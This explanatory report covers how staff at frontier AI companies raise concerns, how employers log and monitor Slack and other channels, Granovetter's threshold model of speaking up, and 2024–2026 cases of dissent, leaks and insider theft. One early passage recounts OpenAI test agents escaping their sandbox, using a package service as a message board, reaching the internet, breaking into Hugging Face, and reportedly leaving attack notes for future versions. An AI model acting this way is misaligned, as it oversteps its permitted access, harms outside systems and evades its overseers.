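# Internal dissent, insider reporting and the monitoring of staff communications at AI companies

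## What channels do staff at AI companies have for raising a concern?

Staff at AI companies can raise a safety concern through formal or informal channels. A formal channel is a reporting route that policy or law has set up, such as a hotline, a board contact or a regulator's portal. An informal channel is anywhere else staff talk, such as a workplace Slack channel, a private group chat or a dinner. The choice affects who else can read the concern and whether a copy survives. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

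### What outsiders cannot see

A frontier developer's test results, incidents and disagreements over whether a model is ready mostly stay inside the company. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from current and former staff, argued that this puts insiders in an unusual position. It said that the companies knew a great deal about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a more sympathetic memoir by a former engineer from July 2025, supports the general picture. It said that OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics supposed, but did not publish most of that work.

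The clearest example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself.) OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity puzzles inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned an internal software-package service into a message board, reached the internet through flaws in the same service, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and announced its involvement on 21 July, but some of its staff had seen signs of the problem much earlier. An internal team observed message-board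 activity and forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an evaluation that was using the message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know about the message board.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have given that early warning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company still did not know whose model had attacked it. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI came forward, other AI executives demanded details, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put off journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. The full report followed on 26 August.

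OpenAI blamed weaknesses in how it escalated early signs, and its account does not suggest that anyone hid the May observation. The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. It also let two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. The incident comes up in later disputes partly because two of the three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn had helped to investigate it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

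### Dissent, internal report, whistleblowing and leak

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer finds that her team skipped a safety test for an upcoming release. She writes in the team's Slack channel that the release should wait. This is internal dissent, which means that staff voice disagreement with a company's decisions inside the company. Her colleagues may agree with her, but none of them has to act on it.

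She then sends the same facts to the head of compliance. This is an internal report, which means a concern raised with someone in the company who has a duty to deal with it. Even if the wording is identical to her Slack post, the change of recipient makes it harder for the company to claim later that nobody responsible knew.

Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the company. An employee who reports a missing test to compliance is a whistleblower if the missing test leaves a real danger. So is one who writes to a regulator, which is closer to what most people picture. Internal reporting and whistleblowing therefore overlap, and using "whistleblower" only for people who go outside the company causes a good deal of confusion.

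A leak is the unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive. An employee who sends a safety test schedule to a reporter without permission has leaked it. She may also have blown the whistle, if publicity can get the test carried out. An engineer who sells source code to a rival has also leaked, but this isn't whistleblowing because it doesn't warn anyone of a problem.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets would help another organisation replicate a system, while confidential information covers anything nonpublic, including internal discussions. By those definitions, the skipped test is confidential but hardly a trade secret, since a competitor couldn't use it to build anything. A company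 that applies one rule to all nonpublic information will treat her disclosure and the engineer's as the same offence.

Real cases are often harder to classify than hers. Unnamed sources told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes on its attack for future versions to use, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. A reader cannot tell whether this was a leak, whistleblowing, both, or an authorised briefing without knowing who the sources were and whether they had permission to talk.

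Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. The researcher's report may not qualify, even if she is called a whistleblower. A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences. It would occur here if a colleague who had also noticed the missing test stayed silent after seeing what happened to her.

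### Who can see what

At OpenAI, "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack", according to *Reflections on OpenAI*. Its author received about ten emails in over a year there and saw senior executives regularly join Slack discussions. The company had a handful of workspaces with different permissions, so a channel open to one workspace was not necessarily open to all staff.

The data an employer can extract from Slack depends on the plan it buys, according to Slack's guide to import and export tools. The employer assigns the roles of "owner" and "admin", which carry the relevant powers. The Slack rows below follow that guide and Slack's *Export your workspace data*. The other rows describe how such systems generally work, and any one company's settings may differ.

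| Channel | Who sees it in ordinary use | What the company can technically obtain | Whether a copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Slack channel | Members of that workspace | Owners and admins can export the messages on every plan | On paid plans, for the life of the workspace unless someone changes the setting |
| Private Slack channel | Members of the channel | On Business+ and Enterprise plans, owners can export it themselves once Slack approves their application. On Free and Pro, they must apply to Slack and show legal process, members' consent or a legal right | As above |
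| Slack direct message | The people in the conversation | As for a private channel. Enterprise owners can also export every conversation of one named person | As above |
| Company email | Sender, recipients and anyone with delegated access to a mailbox | Administrators can usually search and copy all of it | Usually, under the company's retention rules |
| Company laptop | The user | Depends on the software installed. It can capture files, browsing or the screen, including messages that an app encrypts in transit | Depends on the software |
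| Signal on a personal phone, with disappearing messages | The people in the chat | Normally nothing, unless a participant passes it on, opens Signal on a work computer or lets the company manage the phone | The app deletes messages when the timer runs out. Screenshots remain |
| Talk in person | Those present | None of the words, unless someone records them. Calendars and door badges may show who met | In memory and notes |

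The encrypted messaging app Signal offers disappearing messages, which it deletes automatically after a set time. Slack has a similar feature. According to Slack's *Edit message retention settings for specific conversations*, members can set a deletion period for a channel or direct message if owners permit it, and Slack then posts a notice in the conversation.

A researcher who deletes an angry direct message on Slack removes it from the conversation, but her employer may still have a copy that it can export. According to Slack's retention guide, owners can choose to save edited and deleted messages, and companies with approval for full exports can remove messages from view while keeping them in the export files. Salesforce, which owns Slack, says anything already copied to an outside archive for legal searches stays there.

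Similarly, private Slack messages may be visible to more than the participants. UNLV's *Slack Messages and Privacy*, a help page from a university that uses the service, assures staff that only participants see direct messages "during normal use", which does not include an export. Willison (2026) quotes a remark by Brockman that many people at OpenAI connect their ChatGPT to Slack. An assistant connected this way can presumably read much of what its user can, which may include messages in private channels.

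Slack also lets two organisations share a channel, which is convenient when a company works with an outside evaluator. Each organisation's retention settings apply to its own members' messages, but an Enterprise customer's legal-search exports include the whole shared conversation. Both organisations may therefore have copies of what staff write to an evaluator there.

KJZZ reported that Jasmine Wang, one of the employees dismissed in 2026, said publicly that OpenAI had fired her over her access to an executive's inbox. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

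An employer that can export Slack messages might not be legally allowed to use them. Slack leaves it to the customer to have suitable employment agreements and obey the law.

### Logging, monitoring and targeted review

People often confuse three things an employer can do with staff messages. Logging means keeping a copy, whether or not anyone reads it. Monitoring means that people or software routinely scan or read messages. Targeted review means reading a particular person's messages for a stated investigation.

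Slack has different tools for logging, monitoring and targeted review. For logging, a Business+ customer with approval can schedule a full export every week or month. For monitoring, Enterprise customers can connect data-loss-prevention software, which scans messages for sensitive material. For a targeted review, Enterprise customers can export one person's conversations. A company's insider-risk programme, which tries to detect theft, spying or leaks by its own staff, might use all three.

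Logging, monitoring and targeted review need separate answers because they affect the researcher differently. A log may be her best evidence because a dated message proves that she raised the missing test before the release. The same log could identify her long afterwards, so she has reason to ask how long the company keeps it and who can open it. Monitoring reaches all staff, including those with no complaint, and its effect depends largely on what the software looks for. Scanning for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaving the company differs from scanning for the name of a regulator. With targeted review, the awkward questions are who authorised it and when. If it starts the week after her report to compliance, it will look like retaliation even if the company has a real leak to trace.

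A company could reasonably accept one of these practices and refuse another, for instance by keeping every message for possible lawsuits while scanning none of them. But an archive makes it easy to read messages later, so a promise not to monitor is only as reliable as the controls on who can open the archive.

### The 2024 exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, according to the Vox text quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

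Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to accept a non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism even when it reveals no secret. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the sum at stake at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still not free to tell everything he knew, because he remained bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined OpenAI.

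Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Documents leaked to Vox then showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. The signatures cast doubt on his claim that he had not known about the provision, though they do not prove that he had read it. Even if OpenAI never enforced the provision, the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet.

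OpenAI withdrew the terms on 23 May. It told former staff in a memo that it would not cancel any vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement clauses, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson apologised but made an exception for cases where the obligation was mutual, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. By August, OpenAI was describing the release more broadly. Grassley (2024), a US senator, had written to Altman about a complaint from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that the company's agreements were illegally restrictive. OpenAI answered that it had voided the provisions for "all current and former employees" in May, Press Herald (2024) reported.

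On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the withdrawal, 13 current and former staff published the Right to Warn letter. They wanted more than the end of one company's exit terms, and asked frontier developers to commit to four principles:

1. Make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
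3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise risks with those same bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most contentious, because it would excuse some disclosures that a company would call leaks. The signatories limited it by saying that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. Until such a process existed, staff should remain free to go to the public. This leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee with a serious worry and a company with secrets to protect could disagree about that in good faith.

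Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously.

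## How do informal chats help or hinder internal dissent?

Informal chats help internal dissent mainly by showing staff how many of their colleagues share a doubt. They can also hinder it, because a complaint that forty people have endorsed on Slack may never reach anyone with a duty to deal with it. In 2026, staff at several frontier developers argued in chats about political donations, military contracts and the speed of AI research. In some cases their companies then changed course, though it is often unclear whether the arguments were the reason.

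### Granovetter's threshold model

Suppose most of a team thinks a release is premature, but each member believes that few others do. Everyone keeps quiet and takes the others' silence as support for the release. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A Slack thread can easily end it. One person posts the doubt, others add a thumbs-up, and anyone who opens the channel can count them. Nobody could get that count by asking around at a company of 3,000 people, the size Palazzolo gave for OpenAI in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*.

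People in the channel also know that their colleagues have seen the same count. This common knowledge matters because someone deciding whether to speak wants to know what others will do as well as what they think. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, cited common knowledge as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In the July statement, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

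In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled each person as having a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. His main example was a riot, but the model also applies to speaking up at work. An employee with a threshold of 0 will post a criticism alone, while one with a threshold of 5 will wait until five colleagues have done so.

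Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 posts first, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to post. Their two posts prompt the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have posted.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other 99 stay the same, the first employee still posts, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to post. One person posts instead of 100, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

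Both results follow from the same rule. If N people have spoken so far, the people who will have spoken after the next round are those whose threshold is N or less. The process stops when a round adds nobody.

A manager who sees a single complaint in a channel therefore can't conclude that the other 99 people are content. Nor can the manager conclude that everyone is unhappy if all 100 complain, because the employee with threshold 99 may have joined only because it was awkward to be the last one silent.

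In the model, everyone sees the same count and gives each colleague equal weight, but a post from a chief scientist presumably moves more people than one from a new hire. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, so the model is more useful for explaining why a small difference could matter than for predicting who will speak.

### How fear raises thresholds

An employee who thinks that managers are reading a channel will want more colleagues to speak up before she posts in it. In the model, this raises her threshold. If thresholds again run from 0 to 99, and everyone's rises by one except that of the person willing to speak alone, only that person speaks. If that person's threshold also rises by one, nobody speaks, even though nobody has changed their mind about the release.

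Debate can survive more fear in a group where more people are willing to speak first. Suppose ten of the 100 have a threshold of 0 and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90. Everyone ends up speaking. If fear raises those 90 thresholds by nine each, everyone still speaks, although only one more person joins in each round. If it raises them by ten, only the original ten speak. So a company could tighten its monitoring several times with no visible effect on debate, then lose most of the debate when it tightens monitoring once more.

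OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 may have made other staff more reluctant to speak. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Afterwards, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way the company had handled their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They are parties to the dispute, and this is their impression of other people's feelings.

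OpenAI says it did not dismiss the researchers for raising concerns and encourages internal discussion of safety. But Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* pointed out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so the remaining staff can't learn much from the denial. Staff may also feel less safe using private apps. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story, reported that OpenAI's security staff examined the researchers' personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. Research on silence at work offers firmer evidence on whether monitoring generally has this effect.

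Organisers can also try to lower thresholds. Anonymous signatures let a person add to the count without giving her name to her employer. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, in which researchers promise to halt work on AI capabilities if a stated condition is met. This makes signing less risky for the first person, because she does not have to stop work alone. The paper also argues that the number of signatures could raise awareness even if the halt were never triggered.

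### The Slack messages about Leading the Future

The best-documented case concerns Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. (A super PAC is a US political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.) Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Some OpenAI staff saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation.

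In the spring of 2026, staff took their objections to OpenAI's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's connection to the super PAC, one employee told the AI policy publication Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it described the Brockmans' support as personal and said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had previewed the statement for staff that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages.

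Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife had no plans to donate more at this time. He made no public announcement. Outsiders learned of the decision at the end of September, when the New York Times obtained the message.

Semafor reported in its headline that employees forced Brockman to back down. The strongest evidence for this is that Brockman himself brought up the effect on staff. The timing is less clear, because Leading the Future had said in February that the second payment would arrive by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may have been having doubts for other reasons, or earlier complaints from staff may have reached him. In an interview that May, he said he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending.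 The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC to which some OpenAI employees planned to give a combined total of more than $200,000, credited pressure from inside and outside the company.

The practical result was also limited. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Leading the Future was still spending millions of dollars to influence at least 48 congressional races. Its funding included the Brockmans' first $25 million and another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

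OpenAI changed its position on legislation in the same months. After staff expressed disappointment that it supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability, the company dropped that support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Researchers and other employees told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the pace of the company's own technological advances ultimately drove policy. Both explanations could be true, because the people arguing on Slack were often the ones watching the technology advance. Curi's sources close to the companies gave another reason, that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI.

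### Anthropic's group chat after Jacob Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story.

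Coxon's colleagues discussed his posts in a group chat that the New York Times viewed. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote, according to Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public" and called it a good thing.

These remarks suggest that people in the chat already knew that others shared their worries. Coxon had a similar view of the company as a whole. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". They had mostly held back from speaking in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said in the version of the New York Times story carried by The Irish Times that this was because people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist.

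Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that Coxon was correct. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Within the week, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

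This looks like Granovetter's process, with each statement making the next one easier, but the speakers also shared a cause for alarm. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and nine people told the New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do about it. Coxon said the incident had added to his concerns. Some of those who spoke in September might soon have done so even if no one else had.

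Executives responded within days. Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On the Saturday, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, backed the effort.

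Coxon's resignation and the staff reaction probably affected the timing, since six people told the New York Times that AI workers were urging executives to pause. It is harder to show that they changed anyone's mind. Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and called for regulation the year before. Paddo, a software blogger, described Amodei's essay as a plan to keep building. The companies also had reasons not to slow down. Both were planning to sell shares to the public, Chinese competitors were close behind, and an agreement among rivals to pause might break antitrust law.

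Anthropic's staff can also disagree more openly in "notebook" channels, where they post their thinking for colleagues to read. A doubt posted there can reach people who would never be invited to a private group chat, including managers who could act on it. But those managers also see the writer's name, so notebooks probably suit people with a low threshold for speaking up better than people who are already nervous.

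### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It started as a sideline, and its aims were stronger safeguards and a way for staff to make companies keep their promises on safety by acting together. Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage.

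Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* reports that by November the Coalition was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. The essay argues that staff can begin without a recognised union, because two or more workers acting together already have some legal rights. It also argues that agreements between employee groups would get less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, so staff could perhaps arrange a slowdown that their executives could not.

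The essay argues mostly from scarcity. A dozen top researchers who threaten to leave can make a company negotiate, whatever the law says, because it could hardly replace them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin similarly argues that staff objections work partly because companies fear employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Curi reported that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. If scarcity is the main source of influence, a recruiter or contractor who raises the same concern can expect much less attention.

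### The staff letter, the court brief and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In February 2026, Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. The signatories said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

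The logic of thresholds can apply to companies as well as people. An executive might refuse a contract if she knew that her rivals would refuse too, and a cross-company letter could give her some evidence of that. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. An early count found more than 160 signatories from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. That was a small share of the workforce, since Google's parent company alone employed nearly 200,000 people.

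Despite the letter, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, apparently accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected. Current and former OpenAI employees criticised the deal on social media, and uninstalls of ChatGPT surged over the weekend. On the Monday night, OpenAI announced changes to the contract, The Information reported. The new wording barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data, which would include records the government buys from data brokers. Altman added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services.

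There is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders were worried about their staff. The head of national security partnerships, a safety researcher and Altman all tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail. But customers were leaving in the same few days, and no public evidence separates the effect of staff pressure from that of customer pressure. The changes also addressed only part of what the letter asked for. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes OpenAI's contract as allowing autonomous kill chains, in which AI carries out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

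Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got.

The employees' court brief came a week after the contract changes, so it can't have caused them. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed it to support Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's competitiveness.

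Google's experience in 2018 helps explain why staff now organise across companies. Employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images, and their objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its analysis.

### When talk replaces a report

A long Slack thread can feel like action to the people in it. A researcher whose team skipped a safety test might get forty thumbs-up on a post about it and reasonably assume that the company now knows, even though she has not made an internal report.

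The forty colleagues also have a reason to do nothing. Each can see that thirty-nine others know about the missing test and might assume that one of them has reported it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The visible count that makes people more willing to speak may therefore also make each of them less likely to act. Early warnings of the Hugging Face break-in also failed to reach the leaders who needed them, although OpenAI's account does not blame chat for this. A simple remedy would be for somebody in the thread to take responsibility for filing the report and then post the date she filed it.

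Chats also leave people out. About a dozen employees told the New York Times that AI researchers had gathered in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners after Coxon resigned. A new hire or someone in a distant office may not get an invitation to the dinners. Some staff joked that they had lost count of their private group chats about AI safety, and splitting people among so many chats can keep dissent from spreading. The 100 employees with thresholds from 0 to 99 would all speak in a shared channel. If those with even thresholds were in one chat and those with odd thresholds in another, one person would speak in the first chat and nobody would follow, because the next threshold is 2. Nobody would start in the second chat, because the lowest threshold there is 1.

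A chat can put pressure on people who disagree with the majority. When a thread is full of alarm about a release, an employee who thinks the release is safe needs courage to say so, and seeing eighty reactions to the alarmed messages can make her think she is alone. She may be right about the release. If she stayed silent, her colleagues would miss an argument they needed to hear, and a manager reading the thread would overestimate how far the staff agreed.

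*Pacing the Frontier* shows that a count of signatures is hard to interpret even when people sign by name. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi took its 1,224 signatures as a sign of more support than he had expected. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about a good deal. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so for many employees signing was hardly an act of dissent. Jasmine Wang, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of frontier developers' staff. The rest may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never got round to it.

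Staff also need to know about a decision before they can argue about it. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill privately, in a way that made it hard for insiders to object. The bill would have limited US states' power to regulate AI. After people attacked the draft online, the company said it would rewrite the disputed language. Active Slack discussion would have been little help to employees who had not heard of the bill.

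Finally, chats can leak to journalists, who obtained or viewed messages in both the Brockman and Anthropic cases. Outsiders would know much less about either case without those leaks. But the people who wrote in Anthropic's group chat may not have expected the New York Times to read it. An employer that fears more such stories may look for the source, restrict the channel or delete its history, as Palantir has done with staff messages on Slack. Each of these responses gives employees a reason to wait until more colleagues have spoken up before they post.

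## How do AI companies monitor staff communications, and for what reasons?

AI companies monitor staff communications mainly to catch theft, spying and leaks. A hacker has read OpenAI's internal messages, and a jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets. But a search for leakers can also expose an employee who warned a journalist about a danger, and Microsoft flagged staff emails during a protest against its contracts. Outsiders know only part of how this monitoring works, and much of what they know comes from court papers and unnamed sources.

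### The 2023 breach and the warnings about access

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*, a New York Times story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff that April and informed the board. They made no public announcement, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state, and they did not tell the FBI.

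OpenAI has since said that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. This is only mildly reassuring, because the hacker still obtained details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with board members. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired him and another researcher in the spring of 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said his dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI said his security concerns had nothing to do with the firing.

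Five people told Reuters that employees were raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. The employees' main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub.

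The repository's density may have put off some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the repository from there. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain its model weights. One person told Reuters that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

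These incidents support limiting access to information more than they support reading staff messages. In 2023 the hacker stole staff messages, and a complete archive of them, or a tool that can search them all, would be an even more attractive target. Similarly, in October 2026 the startup Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

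Limiting access also has drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them find new ideas. This openness presumably also helps researchers notice dangers in other teams' work.

### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

Access limits are less effective against a thief whose job requires the access. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began taking files about the company's AI supercomputers in May 2022. CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reported that he took more than 500 files and that Google first learned of it in December 2023. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reported that he had allegedly evaded Google's data-loss-prevention systems. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

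Google's badge records were also misleading, because a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at his building to make it look as if he was there while he was in China. Google discovered this from surveillance footage after Ding resigned, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. OpenAI fired him the same day, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

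Prosecutors say that one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. They also allege that he uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, made AI transcripts of them and was often in touch with people tied to the Saudi government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

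It is still unclear whether this was spying. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said in November they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later they told the court that he had trade-secret material on his computer. The judge, who had refused bail in October, said there was "no spy story" at present and released him on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

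Foreign governments recruit insiders at technology companies. In 2022, a court found a former Twitter worker guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

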